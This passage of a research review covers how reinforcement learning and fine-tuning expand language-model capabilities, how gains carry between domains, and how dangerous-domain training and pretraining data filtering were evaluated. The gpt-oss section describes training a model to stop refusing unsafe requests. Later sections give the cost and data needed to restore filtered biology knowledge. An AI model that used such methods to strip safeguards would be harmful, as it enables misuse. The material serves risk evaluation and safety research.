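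Both stages appeared in the paper's toy model with three possible answers, but the rare correct answer earned a larger reward than the common one. A pass-or-fail verifier rewards all correct answers equally, which removes most of the reason for the rare one to catch up.

Their experiments with real models give limited support. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO left pass@256 on the 2025 AIME at 46.7%, the same as for the base model. A version that learned only from attempts with below-average rewards raised it to 66.7%, or six more problems out of 30. The variety of the model's output fell sharply with ordinary GRPO and did not recover, whereas with the other versions it later recovered. Longer training alone may therefore never reach the second stage, as Chen and colleagues' results also suggest.

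### From zero to every puzzle

Sun and colleagues produced the most striking expansion of a model's abilities in September 2025. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colors.

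The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters), produced no fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. After training on 742 HAS puzzles, it had a 100% success rate on the 100 test puzzles.

With a pass-or-fail reward for the whole program, the model made no progress because it never wrote a program that passed. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose at first but leveled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

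Training succeeded when a short warm-up with partial credit preceded the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 further steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each. At a 1% success rate, about seven of the 48 puzzles would be solved at least once, which is enough for the model to learn from the pass-or-fail reward.

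In this run, the researchers trained the model only on HAS puzzles, without teaching the component skills first. Partial credit is a crude substitute for teaching those skills, since a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted. The model may still have learned some components along the way, such as how to use the new language or keep track of a partly matched sequence. But the training curves cover only the HAS puzzles, so we can't tell from them whether such skills improved before the jump, with it or not at all. The result is therefore a capability spike, but we don't know whether it was out of order.

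In a separate run, the researchers taught easier skills first. The model trained on three basic puzzle families, then on one about recognizing patterns in the tape, and finally on HAS, which it almost completely mastered. When the researchers replaced the pattern puzzles with equally difficult ones about reading the tape as a number, the model made little progress on HAS. The intermediate training helped only when it involved the same kind of reasoning as HAS.

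Testing the starting model 128 times per puzzle would have given no warning of the jump. Testing the model after the warm-up might have, because its success rate was no longer zero, so a few hundred attempts per puzzle could have produced some successes. The share of test cases passed had risen even earlier.

A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. However, partial credit did not work on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, where the model passed a few more test cases but never solved a whole puzzle.

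The team also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. Afterwards the model solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined two complications, up from almost none. It clearly had the component skills before it could combine them. It still solved almost none of the tasks that needed a different approach, such as simulating balls that bounce in a perfectly repeating pattern.

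### Agents that search for information

An agent can use what it learns from one action to choose the next, which might allow it to develop abilities that repeated sampling of the base model would not reveal. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) extended pass@k to test this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T interactions with the environment.

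They define expansion as the trained agent solving at least one problem that the base agent can't solve with any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means that both agents can solve a problem but the trained one succeeds more often on a single attempt. Since no experiment can make unlimited attempts, they used 64 attempts with up to five searches each. By the formula above, an agent could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on a problem that counts as unsolvable.

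The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and rewarded only answers that matched the correct one. Half the questions needed two independent searches, such as looking up two things to compare them. The other half needed two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film.

On 100 new sequential questions, the base agent solved 77 at least once and the trained agent solved 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent never did, and failed one that the base agent had solved. It did slightly worse than the base agent on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead at about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

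On sequential questions, the agent had only five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, so some turnover happens by chance. The paper concludes that the expansion is specific to sequential questions, but the comparison questions also showed five gains and one loss. The two groups combined had ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training helped with searching in general, with no sign that it helped more on sequential tasks.

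The paper attributes the gains to training that shifted the agent toward strategies it already used occasionally and improved its use of the information it found. This also sounds like sharpening. If a strategy goes from very rare to fairly common, problems that depend on it will look newly solvable at 64 attempts. Sharpening can therefore look like expansion, depending on the number of attempts allowed.

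### Adding worked solutions

In curriculum experiments from June 2026, Cai and colleagues combined RLVR with fine-tuning on 20 to 43 worked solutions per round. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, but the five results in that average were quite different.

After the curriculum, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 90 of the 170 test problems, out of 560, on which it had previously failed all 256 attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that made up most of the test, the curriculum raised its pass@256 from 73.6% to 88.0%, while ordinary RLVR lowered it to 55.4%. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR worked better on two of the three benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, compared with 33.3% for the curriculum.

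A few dozen examples can thus make many new problems solvable for at least some models, probably by showing them methods they can then practice on other problems. This is relevant to developers, who routinely combine training on examples with reinforcement learning, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

### Where the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they come from different tasks and rewards. The largest gains from a zero success rate involved partial credit, worked solutions or easier related tasks, as the theory predicts. Training on familiar mathematics with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards mainly raised pass@1.

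Results for ordinary RLVR in mathematics conflict, with pass@256 rising in some experiments and falling in others. Cai and colleagues' results for Llama and Qwen3 show that the starting model is part of the reason. Answer limits and small benchmarks probably account for some of the rest, since a single AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Training length does not resolve the conflict, because Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that more steps narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, while the ProRL team reported the opposite with a different recipe.

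All the trained models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger base model may already solve more problems occasionally, which would leave more to sharpen, or it may make better use of partial credit. The jump from solving no puzzles to solving all of them also occurred in an artificial game with exact tests and hundreds of similar puzzles. A model learning to break into real networks would get less practice of that kind, although a developer could build simulated networks that provide it.

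Evaluators who sample a base model can miss rare successes that training would reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 256 attempts at one task has only a 2.5% chance of seeing a success. A developer who makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 similar tasks during training would expect about six successes, and the training can reinforce each one. A useful test therefore needs many related tasks and scores for partial progress, as well as many attempts at each task. Evaluators also need to know whether the developer plans to add worked solutions or partial credit, because a model that never succeeds alone may succeed after a little help.

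## How far gains in one domain carry to others

Training in one domain can change a model's scores in others. If practice at mathematics also improves programming, logic and biology, the model's skills rise together and isolated capability spikes should be rare. But any domain with enough training tasks can produce its own spike if practice helps only with the tasks the developer chose. For out-of-order spikes, transfer between a dangerous task and its precursor skills matters most.

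In experiments on small models, training in other domains improves some skills much more than others. Mathematics scores rise after many kinds of training, probably because the models already learned much of the mathematics in pretraining. Logic puzzle scores rise mainly after training on the same kind of puzzle. Some of the apparent transfer only reflects models learning to give answers in the format a test requires.

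### How training on one domain reaches another

All domains share the same weights, so a training step on one domain can change a model's behavior in every other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a standard approximation of this effect. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two domains, the directions in which a change of weights would increase each domain's training loss fastest. A small step of size η that reduces the loss on the first domain changes the loss on the second by about

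−η⟨g₁, g₂⟩

If the gradients for two domains, g₁ and g₂, point in similar directions, their inner product ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is positive, and training on the first domain also improves the second. The inner product is zero if the gradients are at right angles and negative if the domains conflict. One team estimated these similarities during training and favored domains whose gradients pointed in similar directions to those of the other domains. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method based only on how much the model could currently learn from each domain.

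Because the inner product of two domains' gradients is the same in both directions, a single small training step on mathematics should reduce the loss on logic as much as a step on logic reduces the loss on mathematics. The large asymmetries in the experiments must therefore build up over many steps or come from how small improvements translate into test scores.

### The main results

To measure how far gains carry over, researchers usually train each copy of a model on one domain and test it on all of them. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, code and puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 training problems in each. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 100 programs that generate checkable problems, from algebra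 to games.

Other studies varied the training method or the kind of task. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using only mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkable problems with open-ended chat. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples to false theorems.

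The table shows some of their results, grouped by the domain tested. The chat training used a reward model instead of a verifier. A reward model is a second model that scores answers according to human preferences. The counterexample training included some fine-tuning on examples.

| Trained domain | Tested domain | Model | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen3-4B-Base | +25.7 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
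| Logic | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen3-4B-Base | +24.2 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Puzzles | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen3-4B-Base | +18.2 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Chat | Mathematics (MATH500) | Qwen3-4B-Base | +7.6 | Yin and colleagues |
| Counterexamples | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen3-4B | +5 | Zouak and colleagues |
| Algorithms | Algebra | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +29.1 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
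| Code | Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.3 | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code (HumanEval) | Qwen3-4B-Base | +24.4 | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Qwen3-14B-Base | +10.9 | Huan and colleagues |
| Algebra | Algorithms | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +7.2 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Tables | Simulation | Qwen3-1.7B | +14.6 | Yang, Liu and colleagues |
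| Mathematics | Simulation | Qwen3-1.7B | +5.0 | Yang, Liu and colleagues |
| Logic | Logic | Qwen3-4B-Base | +76.6 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Logic | Qwen3-4B-Base | +9.0 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Puzzles | Puzzles | Qwen3-4B-Base | +26.7 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | Qwen3-4B-Base | +3.8 | Yang, Wang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | +13.4 | Li and colleagues |

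### Mathematics improves after many kinds of training

*When Domains Interact* reports that training on logic raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues found a similar effect from training on chat. Using a reward model that had no access to reference answers, chat training raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for mathematics training with a verifier. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4%. Mathematics training kept a small advantage on the hardest problems, raising the average AIME score from 7.7% to 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for chat training.

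In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiments, training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 points but produced little improvement at games. The model therefore probably gained something other than skill at games, perhaps a more careful way of working through problems or a more reliable way of presenting answers.

Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that their model had seen so much mathematics in pretraining that training in any domain could elicit it. They did not test this, and there are exceptions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies, found that mathematics was the hardest of four domains to improve by training on other domains. Training on database queries lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by four points. At Microsoft AI, training on software tasks did not affect performance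 in mathematics, perhaps because training on mathematics had already elicited most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

The same papers have conflicting results on whether mathematics training helps with other subjects. Mathematics transferred best in the study of guaranteed accuracies but was among the worst of the six domains that Yang, Liu and colleagues studied. Domains probably have no fixed ranking, since the result depends on the starting model and on which other domains a team includes.

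### Logic and puzzles need their own data

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested logic with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on these puzzles raised the score from 21% to 98%, while training on the other three domains raised it only to between 26% and 33%. On a mixed set of 36 other puzzle types, training on those types brought the score to 29%, and no other training brought it above 6.2%.

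Gains can fail to carry over even from one type of puzzle to another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles and raised its score on them from 17.9% to 94.3%. Training on grid puzzles, in which the model fills in a table from clues, left the knights-and-knaves score at 16.6%. In the instruction-tuned version, training on knights and knaves lowered the grid-puzzle score from 31.5% to 17.9%.

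Some mathematical tasks also benefit little from training on others. Training on ordinary competition problems raised the base model's MATH500 score by 19.6 points, but its score on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, fell from 1.1% to 0.04% because the model kept breaking the rule that it must use every number exactly once. Training on Countdown itself raised the score to 76.6%.

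Large, isolated capability spikes are therefore easy to produce in small models. An evaluator who tested only grid puzzles would not detect a 76-point jump on knights-and-knaves puzzles, although people would call both logic puzzles. None of these experiments shows an out-of-order spike, because the researchers did not separately test the component skills, such as keeping track of what follows from an assumption.

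The order of training also matters. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then mathematics, its science score ended 12.9 points below that of a model trained on science alone, while the reverse order left it 2.5 points above. A precursor score may therefore stay flat or fall because later training has undone an earlier gain. Mixing the domains can prevent some of this. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone.

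### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Chat training helped with checkable problems much more than training on checkable problems helped with chat. Yin and colleagues measured chat quality on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares answers with those of a reference model. Training on checkable problems with a verifier raised the win rate from 4% to 30–35%, while chat training with a reward model raised it to 61%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts also reached only 30%.

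Both the prompts and the reward mattered. Using the reward model on mathematics prompts raised the verifier-trained model's win rate by only 4.4 points, presumably because people have little reason to prefer one correct answer to a mathematics problem over another.

Chat training raised scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, by 23.8 points. This complicates the prediction that spikes appear where developers have built training tasks. A list of those tasks can show which new skills a developer is trying to build, but it may leave out existing skills that other training brings out.

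### Rewards that carry no information

If a base model already has a skill, even a reward that carries no information about the right answer might bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 training steps, correct rewards had raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

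Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with false or random rewards. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference between these models and Qwen2.5-Math to their use of code. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. During training with false or random rewards, the share of its answers with code rose from 65% to 90% or more.

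The shift toward code can't account for the whole gain. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the rise in code use from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would have added about 12. At least 9 points must have come from something else.

Nor is it obvious why random rewards should favor any habit, since their pushes ought to cancel out on average. There are three main explanations:

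- In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's cap on how far one update can push the probabilities. They argue that it favors whatever the model already tends to do.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, it found the cap's effect too small to carry a signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family as well. It argues that stronger models gain because fewer of the answers that random rewards reinforce are wrong.
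- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suspects that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the weak and false rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. This suggests that memorization is at least part of the explanation.

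### Testing what the base model already holds

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the most direct test. They took saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, from different points in its pretraining, and trained each on arithmetic word problems. They generated the problems themselves, so the model could not have memorized the test. The results show the average gain in points:

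| Text seen before the experiment | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | not given here | +26.8 |

The last row comes from mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text.

By then, the model could improve without being told which answers were right, but the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs with random rewards produced most of the gain, and only three of the 12 mid-training versions gained more than 10 points on average.

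Mao and colleagues trained the last two versions on identical attempts with identical random rewards to rule out better attempts as the cause. The mid-training version still gained more, with 13.7 points versus 2.9 on one set of attempts and 4.5 versus 0.6 on the other. The difference therefore came from what the model had already learned.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the training must have brought out something that was already there. They acknowledge that this may have been a way of reasoning or merely a more reliable way of producing answers.

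These results support the explanation that mathematics improves easily because the base model already holds much of the skill. They also show that a low starting score is a poor guide to how easily training can bring out a skill. Two versions of the model both started at 3.5%, but the same training with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55% in their best runs. Evaluators could tell such models apart by training each one briefly.

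### Answer formats and low starting scores

A model that learns to finish its answers and put them in the right place will score higher on many tests without reasoning any better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for comparing trained models' scores with baseline scores that ordinary prompting could have raised.

The same problem affects the transfer experiments. Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 40% on MATH500 in Yang, Wang and colleagues' training runs but at 71.6% in Yin and colleagues' tests, a gap larger than any transfer into mathematics that either team reported. On GPQA, the science test Yang, Wang and colleagues used, the model started at 8 to 11%, although guessing among the four options would score 25%. Mathematics training raised the score by 9 points, to 19.6%, which is still below guessing. Much of this gain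 probably came from the model giving more answers that the grader could read.

Format may also explain why Li and colleagues found that mathematics training harmed coding while Yin and colleagues found that it helped. Li and colleagues' base model gained 12 points on HumanEval but lost 26 on MBPP after training on competition problems, though both benchmarks test short programs. They also tested a puzzle-trained model with three templates, the fixed wording around each question. It scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on MBPP, depending on the template. The highest score nearly matches the 64.8% it scored before training, so the apparent loss of coding skill largely disappeared with that template.

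Some gains carry over to other domains even after discounting improvements in answer format. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH500 and found that reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% to about 20% of answers, while correct reasoning in the wrong format was rare throughout. Zouak and colleagues' model rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, but 42 of those 52 points came from the initial fine-tuning, which taught it to follow the answer format. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems where format was not an obstacle, fine-tuning did not help, and reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%.

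### Related skills that move apart

Zouak and colleagues' experiment also comes closest to the pattern of an out-of-order spike. Someone who can find counterexamples to false theorems should presumably also be able to recognize a true one. The team tested both skills at each stage, and averaged the results for the trained models over four runs:

| Model | Finds a counterexample | Recognizes a true theorem |
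|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 27% |
| After reinforcement learning with partial credit | 49% | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing credit | 46% | 66% |

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on counterexamples alone. The model learned to offer a counterexample to everything, and its recognition of true theorems fell to zero. Much of this habit persisted under partial credit, because a failed counterexample could still score points while giving up was penalized. With all-or-nothing credit, giving up scored no worse than a wrong answer, and the model learned to give up when it was unsure.

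The two trained models were about equally good at the target task but 33 points apart on a closely related skill, so a score on one can't substitute for a score on the other. But recognizing true theorems may not be a precursor to finding counterexamples, and the starting model's low score mostly reflects answers that ran out of space before giving a verdict.

Huan and colleagues also found that the training method affects related skills. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 70.0% on a test of following instructions, compared with 69.2% before training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems, it scored about 42%. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's choice of words less than fine-tuning did, and mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", which are useful in any subject. Gains may therefore carry over less to other domains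 when developers add many worked solutions than when they rely on reinforcement learning.

### Larger models and other families

The largest model in these controlled experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. The family affects how much a model gains from training. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same kinds of generated mathematics problems. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics test, and the Llama model gained 1.1.

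Evidence from larger models is less controlled. Stojanovski and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored around 60% across the tasks they generated, compared with around 40% for strong general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests broad transfer, but the models also differed in many ways besides reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 improved far more in physics than in biology, which suggests that transfer at that scale was uneven too. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models and found that, in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains.

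Gains could carry further or less far in larger models. A larger model has learned more in pretraining, so unrelated training could bring out more skills. But developers have already trained today's leading models on many domains, which may leave fewer skills to bring out and make further gains depend more on new tasks. The effect on a dangerous skill probably depends on how much the pretraining data covered it. If the data covered it extensively, the skill could behave like mathematics and improve after training on something harmless. If the data covered little of it, the skill would probably behave more like knights and knaves, and a sharp rise would require tasks built for that purpose.

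## Experiments that trained for a dangerous domain or removed it from the data

Some researchers have studied dangerous skills by taking a finished model and training it further on biology or computer security. Others removed a dangerous domain from the pretraining data and then tried to teach it to the model. Because these teams chose what to change, they knew what caused the difference in scores. Released models differ in many ways, so comparing them rarely shows the cause.

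None of these experiments took a model past a dangerous threshold. In the most ambitious one, extra training raised biology scores mainly by removing refusals and improving web search, and barely changed computer security scores. The experiments that filtered training data suggest that a model doesn't recover the missing facts through unrelated training, but can use them once someone supplies the right documents.

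### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. Before the release, OpenAI staff tried to find out how dangerous such training could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had skilled engineers, expert data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools.

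The threshold was "High" capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little effect on its general abilities. It then trained one version for each domain:

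- The biology version learned to answer questions with the help of a web browser. Its training data included expert material and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. The team added these protocols because finding such errors was the skill on which the model was furthest behind human experts.
- The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw or solving a technical puzzle. The training set included high school and university challenges, and the team kept the professional ones for the final test.

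In both domains, the team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology scores rose, but partly because refusals stopped

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the biology version with human experts on several tests:

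| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | about 20% | above |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) | above |
| Errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | below |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

On the written questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. Versions that no longer refused could handle all five stages that the test covers, even without biology training. A chart of the scores would show a jump from zero to above expert level, but most of that jump would come from removing the refusals.

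The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on the practical knowledge test and lower on the others. On four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The team gave the open models no extra training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model using the browser and no longer refusing requests. They trained on all the biology material together, so the results don't show how much the expert data added. The trained version still fell short of experts at finding protocol errors, the skill the team had targeted most deliberately.

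### Why the cyber training did so little

The cyber version's score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The two OpenAI documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes, while the model card reports none.

The improvement in biology came mainly from removing refusals and from browsing, but neither added much on the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The trained version didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

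The remaining failures came mostly from the model misjudging how long its commands could run, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches. These problems had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why more training on security tasks added so little.

The small number of tasks may also have mattered. Microsoft AI built about a thousand times as many tasks for software engineering. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

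The model had rare successes that more training might have reinforced. The team extended its pass@k curve and estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. Other methods, such as fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a few hundred challenges does not produce a spike in a model like gpt-oss, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer built thousands of cyber environments.

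The experiment also cannot show whether easier skills would have improved first. The university challenges would have been a natural test of precursor skills, but the team used them for training, so it left out the cyber version's scores. It also published no separate before-and-after scores for general skills such as managing time, although weakness in these skills seemed to limit the model's performance.

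No developer appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a stronger open model, and the original comparison soon became dated. OpenAI's models improved from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Open models have advanced too. In a test by government agencies, the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, TechInformed reports. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

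Such a model presumably makes fewer of the basic mistakes that limited gpt-oss. Training on security could then have more effect, because more of the model's failures would have causes that such training can fix. It could also have less effect, if general training has already taught the model most of what the exercises teach.

### Removing a domain from pretraining

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. It had not made the same reduction for the older o4-mini, but the two models had about the same biology scores after OpenAI removed their refusals. Half the coverage of a subject may be enough for a model to learn it.

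More thorough filtering has a large effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

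The researchers tested the models on questions about dual-use biology, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in other subjects.

Filtering also seems to become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

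After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much compute. It scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology. Broad ability and knowledge of biology were therefore poor substitutes for training on medical text.

### Training the domain back in

The reverse experiment starts with a filtered model and measures how much training it takes to restore the missing domain. O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia text. This didn't change the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology, but it quickly restored knowledge that another method had suppressed after pretraining. Similarly, in the experiments with random rewards, unrelated training could bring out a skill only if the model already had it.

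They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the text used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to that point, while a later paper by other researchers describes that as roughly the point where the models fully recover.

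*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more precisely, though for a different kind of model. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of ordinary text. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and counted a skill as recovered when the filtered model matched the unfiltered one.

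In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. General progress therefore carried over only partly to the missing domain. Most of the shortfall came from a single family of viruses.

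Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing time and used at most 0.4% as many tokens as pretraining. Larger models needed a larger share of their original training to recover. Maiwald and colleagues note that Rathi and Radford found otherwise for language models, so it's unclear how the cost would grow for a frontier model.

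Getting the right data may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biology, chemistry and cyber material they drew on for their training text and questions had cost more than $200,000 to create. That could deter a small group but would hardly matter to a leading AI company.

### Whether background knowledge is a true precursor

O'Brien and colleagues' most important result for early warning is that the filtered models did well on biology questions when they could read the relevant abstract, although they had never learned the subject. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract for each question.

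Knowledge stored in the weights is therefore not a precursor in Pistillo and Stix's strict sense, at least for questions like these, because a model can get the information it needs from a document. But this exam required reading only one abstract. Real research also requires knowing what to search for, judging conflicting sources and recognizing when an experiment has gone wrong, and a model without background knowledge may be much worse at all of these.

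None of the three filtering teams tried to restore the removed knowledge with reinforcement learning. In theory, rewards alone should be a poor way to teach missing facts. A model that guesses among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, and training can reinforce the correct guess, but that doesn't help the model answer other questions. With a search tool, training can reinforce a method of finding answers, which works for many questions. OpenAI trained its biology version of gpt-oss this way.

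Scores on a closed-book quiz could then stay flat while the model's performance with a browser rose sharply. This would look like an out-of-order spike, although the model had only found the same knowledge in another source. An open-book version of the quiz should reveal this.

### Small models trained on security exercises

Other researchers have trained smaller models on security and reported larger improvements than OpenAI did. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a collection of 658 capture-the-flag challenges that run automatically. Training on 486 verified attempts raised agents' scores by up to 9.9 points on three security benchmarks. OpenAI's fine-tuning on successful attempts had not helped gpt-oss, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what it could from such examples.

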